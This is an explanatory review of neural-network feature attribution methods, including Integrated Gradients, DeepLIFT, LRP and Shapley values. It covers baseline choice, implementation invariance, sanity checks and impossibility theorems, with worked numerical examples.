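One example is a model of a single pixel, $f = 2x + 2$, where $x$ runs from −1 for black to 1 for white. If we store the pixel as $u = (x + 1)/2$, which runs from 0 to 1, the same model becomes $f = 4u$.

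| | Black | Mid-grey | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in either encoding | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Gradient * Input, pixels from −1 to 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient * Input, pixels from 0 to 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT with a black baseline, either encoding | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Gradient * Input gives the black pixel an attribution of −2 in one encoding and 0 in the other, though the picture and the prediction are the same. Using the number that stands for black in each encoding as the baseline removes the difference.

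Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed the same problem in a real network. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs on MNIST digits whose pixels ranged from 0 to 1. They then made a copy for pixels from −1 to 0, keeping the weights but adjusting the first layer's biases to cancel the shift. If the original computes $w \cdot x + b$ and the shift is $m$, the copy uses the bias $b - w \cdot m$. For the same digit, the two networks compute the same activations from the first layer on, and both are 98.3% accurate.

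Plain gradients were identical for the two networks, but the heatmaps from Gradient * Input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline differed. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gave the same heatmap for both networks.

They then added a checkerboard pattern to the input, rather than the same number to every pixel, and again adjusted the biases to cancel it. The checkerboard showed up in the heatmaps of Integrated Gradients with every baseline they tried, even the black one. In another experiment, they used a hand-drawn cat to design a shift that would produce a misleading heatmap of their choice.

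The checkerboard result is less damaging to Integrated Gradients than it looks. Kindermans and colleagues kept using a uniform image as the baseline, although in the new encoding a black image looks like a checkerboard. If the baseline shifts with the data, $x - \bar{x}$ and the gradients along the line from baseline to input stay the same, so the heatmap does too. The user therefore needs to know how the data were processed. Gradient * Input and ε-LRP have no baseline setting to adjust, which is a disadvantage.

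### Choosing a baseline

Recent work is mostly critical of zero as the default baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it "often pathological" because the line from an all-zero input often starts outside the range of the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients. An average input is usually closer to the data but can still be unlike any real example.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three baselines on 500 ImageNet pictures, using a score that combines hiding and revealing pixels. Integrated Gradients did worst with a zero image (0.156), better with the average colour (0.272) and best with a blurred copy of the picture (0.304). But the paper's own method, which follows a different path to the input, did best with zero, and a third method did best with the average colour, so a good baseline for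 one method isn't necessarily good for another.

This kind of test also has a problem, because hiding a pixel means replacing it with something else. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures and found that the ranking changed a lot with the replacement used. They proved that this happens even for a linear model, where Gradient * Input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion are optimal if the test replaces pixels with zeros, but saliency maps are optimal if it adds random noise to them. None of the usual replacements both removed the information and left a picture similar to those the network was trained on. They got a better compromise from an image optimised to leave the network's second-to-last layer inactive.

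*FRInGe* (2026) describes Expected Gradients, which avoids relying on a single baseline by averaging Integrated Gradients over many baselines, typically drawn from the data. The result depends less on any one baseline, but the question becomes how the input differs from a typical one.

Sometimes it is better to choose a baseline that fits a narrower question. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains how a network classifies microscope slides of tissue. For a slide with a tumour, it takes the baseline from slides without one, so the attributions are about what separates the two classes. The paper reports clearer maps than with the usual baselines. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) also sees an advantage in an explicit baseline, because it makes the question clear, but warns that an average state may be one that never occurs. It also tested Integrated Gradients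 on the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaos, using the average state as the baseline. All three variables got little importance near the centre of the system's range, as expected when the input is close to the baseline.

The evidence doesn't show that any one baseline is best. It seems sensible to choose one that fits the question, report it along with the heatmap, and check whether the conclusion holds with a second baseline.

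### The chapter's two footnotes

The 2018 paper found that DeepLIFT fails on networks that multiply signals. In the first footnote of the 2019 chapter, Ancona and colleagues explain that Shrikumar's group designed DeepLIFT for feed-forward networks and assumed no such multiplications. The gradient formulation extends the method to other architectures, but the results there are not guaranteed to be meaningful. This account is fairer to DeepLIFT because it places the failure outside the method's intended scope.

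The second footnote concerns implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions. Sundararajan and his co-authors proposed it because a network often has more weights than it needs, so training could arrive at different weights for the same function. They think this difference shouldn't affect the explanation. Their view is the more natural one for heatmaps, which only cover the inputs, though one could object that an explanation should reflect the different internal steps by which two networks may reach the same answers.

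Ancona and his co-authors state that ε-LRP and DeepLIFT are not implementation invariant, and use the maximum of two positive numbers as an example. A network can compute it directly, as many image networks do in a step called max-pooling, or with three ReLUs:

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = 0.5\,\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)\big)$$

At $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$, the direct version has a derivative of 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so the attributions are 3 and 0. In the other version, the three ReLUs receive 2, −2 and 4, so the first and third have slope 1 and the second has slope 0. The derivative is $0.5 \times (1 + 1) = 1$ for $x_1$ and $0.5 \times (-1 + 1) = 0$ for $x_2$, so the attributions are again 3 and 0. According to the footnote, their software gives the same attributions for both versions with all the gradient-based methods.

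So the example doesn't actually show a failure. With a zero baseline, no biases and only ReLUs, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT both reduce to Gradient * Input, and ordinary derivatives don't depend on the implementation. A counterexample needs a bias, like this pair of networks from the appendix by Sundararajan and his co-authors:

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

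They differ only in whether the 1 comes off after or before the inner ReLU. That matters only when $x_1$ is below 1, and then both networks output 0 anyway, so they compute the same function. At (3, 1) both output 1. With a zero baseline, the attributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
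| ε-LRP | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |

In network A, the outer ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves everything that passes through it. In network B, the outer ReLU's input starts at 0, so its slope is 1. The input of the inner ReLU for $x_1$ goes from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its slope is 2/3 and the attribution to $x_1$ is $3 \times 2/3 = 2$. Both networks' attributions add up to 1, so we can't use completeness to tell which are right.

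Sundararajan and his co-authors report that LRP also gives different answers for the two networks, but the ε-LRP of the 2018 paper doesn't. The treatment of biases may explain this discrepancy. A version of LRP that assigns no relevance to biases produces 1.5 and −0.5 for A, and 2 and −1 for B.

ε-LRP does fail with other nonlinearities. A sigmoid is a shifted and rescaled tanh: $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = 0.5 + 0.5\tanh(z/2)$. For the earlier one-unit network with a sigmoid, ε-LRP gave 1.19 and −0.20. If the programmer writes the same function with tanh, it gives 0.59 and −0.10, because the constant 0.5 now takes half a unit of relevance.

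Max-pooling can cause a different problem for DeepLIFT. The DeepLIFT paper gave no rule for max-pooling, so the 2018 formulation uses the ordinary derivative. Suppose a pooling unit's two inputs are 0 and 1 on the baseline and 3 and 1 on the actual image. Its output rises by 2, from 1 to 3, but using the derivative credits the first input with its whole rise of 3. This breaks completeness even without any multiplication.

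### Choosing a method

| Method | Needs a baseline? | Complete? | Implementation invariant? | Under saturation | Cost | Avoid when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient * Input | No setting; zero is implicit | Not in general | Yes | Gives almost nothing | One forward and one backward pass | The output saturates, or zero has no special meaning in the data |
| ε-LRP | No setting; zero is implicit | Only without biases and with nonlinearities through the origin | No, except in special cases such as ReLU-only networks | Can miss the effect with ReLU; copes better with tanh | One forward and one backward pass | The network uses sigmoid, softplus or gates |
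| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | Yes | Yes, unless products or max-pooling break it | No | Captures the effect | Two forward passes and one backward | The network multiplies signals and the software has no rule for it |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes, apart from approximation error | Yes | Captures the effect, but can pick up noise | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | No baseline makes sense, or the extra passes take too long |
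| Occlusion-1 | Yes, usually zero | No | Yes | Misses redundant features | One forward pass per feature, plus one | There are many features, or several that duplicate one another |

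## Tests, rival views and later use, 2018 to 2026

The comparison above rests mostly on formulas and small examples. Other researchers tested the methods on trained image networks, and the 2019 chapter cites two of their studies. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed that altering a picture too slightly for people to notice can move the heatmap to a very different part of it without changing the predicted class. The attack worked against plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, on pictures from ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

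### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. A heatmap that stays the same once all the weights are random can't be explaining what the network learned.

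They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, failed, as did its hybrid with Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps hardly changed however many layers were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no network.

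Integrated Gradients and Gradient * Input had mixed results. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers in Inception V3, the shape of a bird was still visible in both methods' heatmaps, but the signs of the values changed. The rank correlation, which measures how similarly two heatmaps rank the pixels, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. It stayed high only when the researchers took absolute values first.

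The bird stays visible because both methods multiply the gradients by the input, so even random gradients produce a noisy picture of the bird. Adebayo and colleagues add that ε-LRP and DeepLIFT approximate the same product in ReLU networks. The 2018 paper had left open how much of the sharpness of these heatmaps came from the original picture, and it seems that quite a lot of it did.

In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended Integrated Gradients, which they had helped invent, against an earlier workshop version of the sanity checks. That version took absolute values before comparing heatmaps. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline these pixels get an attribution of exactly zero whatever the network's weights. Two heatmaps that share so many zeros have a high rank correlation even if their other values are random. The correlation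 is above 0.8 when only half of the entries are zero.

They repeated the test on 50 digits. When they excluded the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was randomized. Multiplying an image by two different sets of random numbers gave about the same correlation, 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from the image alone. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

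The two groups hardly disagree about the numbers, since the full version of the sanity checks paper also reports signed correlations near zero. Integrated Gradients attributions do depend on the network's weights, but someone looking at an unsigned heatmap might not notice that the weights had been randomised. Sundararajan and Taly suggest showing positive and negative attributions separately, and agree that visualisation needs more work. They also say they haven't shown attribution methods to be trustworthy, only that this experiment doesn't show them to be untrustworthy.

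The result of a randomisation test also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Heatmaps from trained networks highlighted that object, while those from random networks did not. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed. An ordinary photograph may contain only one object worth highlighting, which makes it harder to tell a good heatmap from an edge detector's output.

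### LRP has more than one rule

LRP's developers raised a different objection in their overview of the method, published in the same Springer volume as the 2019 chapter. They accept that applying LRP's basic rule throughout a ReLU network gives Gradient * Input, but they recommend different rules for different layers, and the equivalence doesn't cover those.

One of their rules strengthens positive weights before dividing up the relevance. For the earlier one-unit network, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$ at $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$, the basic rule gives 6 and −1. Doubling the positive weight makes the weighted inputs 12 and −1, which add up to 11. Dividing the output of 5 in that proportion gives 5.45 and −0.45. The total is still 5, but the evidence against the output counts for less.

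The objection is fair, though the 2018 paper claimed the equivalence only for ε-LRP. A rule like this changes the weights as well as the slopes, so it doesn't fit the modified chain rule. The drawback is that the user has to choose a rule for each layer, and it is harder to say what the resulting numbers measure. Montavon's *Gradient-Based Vs. Propagation-Based Explanations* (2019), another chapter of the volume, compares the two approaches by their axioms.

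### Shapley values

Three of the chapter's four authors were meanwhile working on a method that doesn't use gradients. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, argue for the Shapley value, a solution from game theory to the problem of dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players, and the network's output is the winnings. Start from the baseline, add the features one at a time, and credit each with the change it causes. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

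$$R_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\big]$$

$P$ is the set of all features, $S$ is the set of features already added before feature $i$ is added, and $x_S$ is the input with every feature outside $S$ set to its baseline value. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

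For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at (3, 1) with a zero baseline, there are only two orders:

| Order | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first | 3 | 0 |
| $x_2$ first | 2 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The gradient-based methods give 3 and 0, while Occlusion-1 gives 2 and 0. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is above zero because $x_2$ would have set the output if $x_1$ had been absent. In the one-unit network, where it was unclear whether $x_1$ contributed 6 or 5, its Shapley value is 5.5.

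Ancona and colleagues base their case on completeness and four other axioms. A feature that the function doesn't depend on should get zero attribution. Two features with interchangeable roles and equal values should get equal attributions. If a network is a weighted sum of two smaller ones, its attributions should be the same weighted sum of theirs. Nearly identical inputs should get nearly identical attributions.

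Integrated Gradients can violate the last one. For the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, it attributes the whole output to $x_1$ at (3, 2.99) and to $x_2$ at (2.99, 3). The Shapley values only change from 1.505 and 1.495 to 1.495 and 1.505.

Ancona and colleagues state that the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies all five axioms. Uniqueness results of this kind assume games in which each player is either in or out, so they are less decisive for a feature like brightness, which can be partly present. Integrated Gradients computes a related value, the Aumann–Shapley value, which was designed for games with infinitely many players who each have a negligible effect. Ancona and colleagues question how well that suits a network with a limited number of features, some of which matter a lot. On linear models with a zero baseline, the distinction disappears because Occlusion-1, Gradient * Input,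 Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all give exact Shapley values.

### A faster approximation

The drawback is that an exact calculation needs the output for every subset of the features, which takes $2^N$ runs of the network for $N$ features. That is feasible for up to about 20 or 25 features, but an MNIST image has 784 pixels. Sampling random orders of the features gets closer to the exact answer as the number of samples grows, but it can take thousands of network runs or more.

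Ancona and colleagues proposed Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation, or DASP, which replaces the long list of subsets with a few probability distributions. For each feature $i$, it works like this:

1. Group the subsets by size. The Shapley value equals the feature's average contribution to a random set of $k$ other features, averaged over every $k$ from 0 to $N-1$.
2. For a given $k$, estimate what a random set does to the first layer. A unit's weighted sum follows roughly a bell curve with mean $k\mu$ and variance $k\sigma^2\frac{N-k}{N-1}$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the individual weighted inputs.
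3. Carry the mean and variance up through the network. Weighted sums and ReLUs have exact formulas for both. The method then treats each result as a new bell curve, although after a ReLU it isn't one.
4. Do the same with feature $i$ added to the random set, and subtract the two average outputs.
5. Repeat for other values of $k$ and average the differences.

The variance matters because the network is nonlinear. If the inputs to a ReLU average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, its output averages about 0.4, but applying the ReLU to the average input gives 0.

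DASP needs about $N^2$ evaluations instead of $2^N$. Testing only $K$ evenly spaced sizes reduces this to $KN$. Each evaluation takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary run, because the network carries two numbers per unit. With ten sizes, an MNIST image would take 7,840 evaluations, equivalent to about 15,700 ordinary runs, compared with three passes for DeepLIFT.

Ancona and colleagues tested the accuracy on three networks. The first predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features, few enough that they could compute exact Shapley values by running the network 262,144 times for each of 100 patient records. The second detects short patterns in DNA sequences, and the third classifies MNIST digits. For these two, they used very long sampling runs as the reference, which took about 45 minutes for 50 DNA sequences and about four hours for 50 digits.

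On all three tasks, DASP came closer to the reference Shapley values than Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Occlusion-1, and sampling needed many more evaluations to match it. On the DNA task, the best backward-pass method combined DeepLIFT's two rules, as DeepLIFT's developers had recommended for that task. The test measures closeness to the Shapley value, so it favours DASP only if the Shapley value is the right target.

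Unlike sampling, DASP is not guaranteed to reach the exact Shapley value, however long it runs. The 2022 review *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* also points out that DASP assumes a zero baseline. DeepLIFT has a larger bias but allows other baselines, which is an advantage because the choice of baseline can matter a lot.

### One map can't be both local and global

The 2018 paper distinguished local attribution (the response to a tiny change) from global attribution (the effect compared with a baseline). Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that in general no heatmap can give both kinds of attribution.

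The theorem covers functions made of linear pieces, such as ReLU networks. Srinivas and Fleuret call a heatmap local if it stays the same everywhere within a piece. They call it complete if some formula can recover the network's output from the heatmap and the input, which is looser than requiring the attributions to add up to the output. The two properties conflict because a linear function of $D$ features has $D$ weights and a constant, and $D$ attributions can't encode all $D + 1$ numbers.

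They illustrate the problem with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives:

| Input | Slopes at the input | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3, 1 | 2.5, 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 3, 1 | 4, 4 |
| (4, 4) | 3, 1 | 10, 6 |

The function is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$ at all three points, but the attribution to $x_2$ is larger at the first point, the two are equal at the second, and the attribution to $x_1$ is larger at the third. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counterintuitive. The attributions are still a reasonable answer to the global question, because $x_2$ accounted for more of the rise on the first part of the line from the baseline. They mislead only readers who take them as a description of the slopes.

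Their solution is to give the biases attributions too. For a ReLU network with biases $b$,

$$f(x; b) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b$$

where the first term is the sum of the Gradient * Input attributions. In the one-unit network with a bias of −2, this adds the bias's −2 to the input scores, so the total matches the output.

But the extra attributions don't always answer the user's question. In the saturated network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the whole output is attributed to the constant 1 and none of it to the input. Srinivas and Fleuret accept this because it avoids having to choose a baseline. For image networks, they combine all the terms into a single heatmap, FullGrad. In tests that removed pixels, it beat the methods they compared it with. They acknowledge that FullGrad is a single map, so the theorem applies to it too.

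### No better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a more worrying result about methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Completeness and linearity are two of the properties that Ancona and colleagues used to argue for Shapley values. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

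The theorem concerns what happens to the output if one feature changes somewhat from its present value, for example whether raising a bank customer's credit score would help them get a loan. It proves that, for any two possible answers, no test based on the attribution is guaranteed to tell them apart better than random guessing.

A small example shows why. Suppose a model has one feature, the baseline is 0 and the input is 1.

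| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Slope at 1 | Complete attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $2x - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.75)$ | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| $x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x)$ | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The feature has the same attribution in the first two models, but raising it increases the output of one and lowers the output of the other. The first and third models behave identically near the input but have different attributions because they differ at the baseline, which is far from the input. The ordinary gradient gives the correct direction in all three cases.

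Besides completeness and linearity, the theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user cares about. It also assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple bends elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods give the right answer for linear models.

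The guarantee fails in the worst case, but attributions might still be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They checked whether attributions could predict which direction the output would move when a feature changed by up to 10% of its range, and whether it would move much at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. On tabular data, plain gradients, LIME and gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input sometimes did much better. On images, every method performed close to chance.

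Complete attributions are still useful for the global question, but both tasks in these experiments are local. The investment example in the 2018 paper was already a warning against confusing the two, but people do confuse them. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

They advise defining the question first and then testing it directly by running the model on altered inputs. In one of their examples, the task is to test whether a 5% change in ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. This method is slow, but the answer is much easier to interpret.

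### Transformers and hidden units

The 2018 paper's difficulty with products has become more important because current language models are transformers, which multiply signals in every layer. An attention layer computes a weight for each word and multiplies the word's signal by it. Ordinary derivatives would again credit each factor with the whole product. One way to avoid this is to treat the attention weight as a constant and give all the credit to the signal, which is simple but leaves out why the network gave the word that weight. Another is to split the credit evenly between the weight and the signal.

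Researchers still use the 2018 sanity checks on transformers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) tests an image transformer designed to be interpretable patch by patch. Randomising its layers changed the heatmaps a lot, and the paper presents this as evidence that the heatmaps highlight the regions the model uses. This overstates the result, because a heatmap can depend on the weights and still highlight regions the model doesn't use.

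In *Who Does What in Deep Learning*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) apply Shapley values to the units inside a network. Methods such as SHAP attribute the output to inputs, and can't measure what each unit contributes across the thousands of pixels or words that a generative model produces. So Dixit and colleagues disable combinations of units and measure the effect on the output. This avoids the problem of saturated gradients and needs no special rules for products, but like occlusion, it requires many runs and a decision about what counts as absent.
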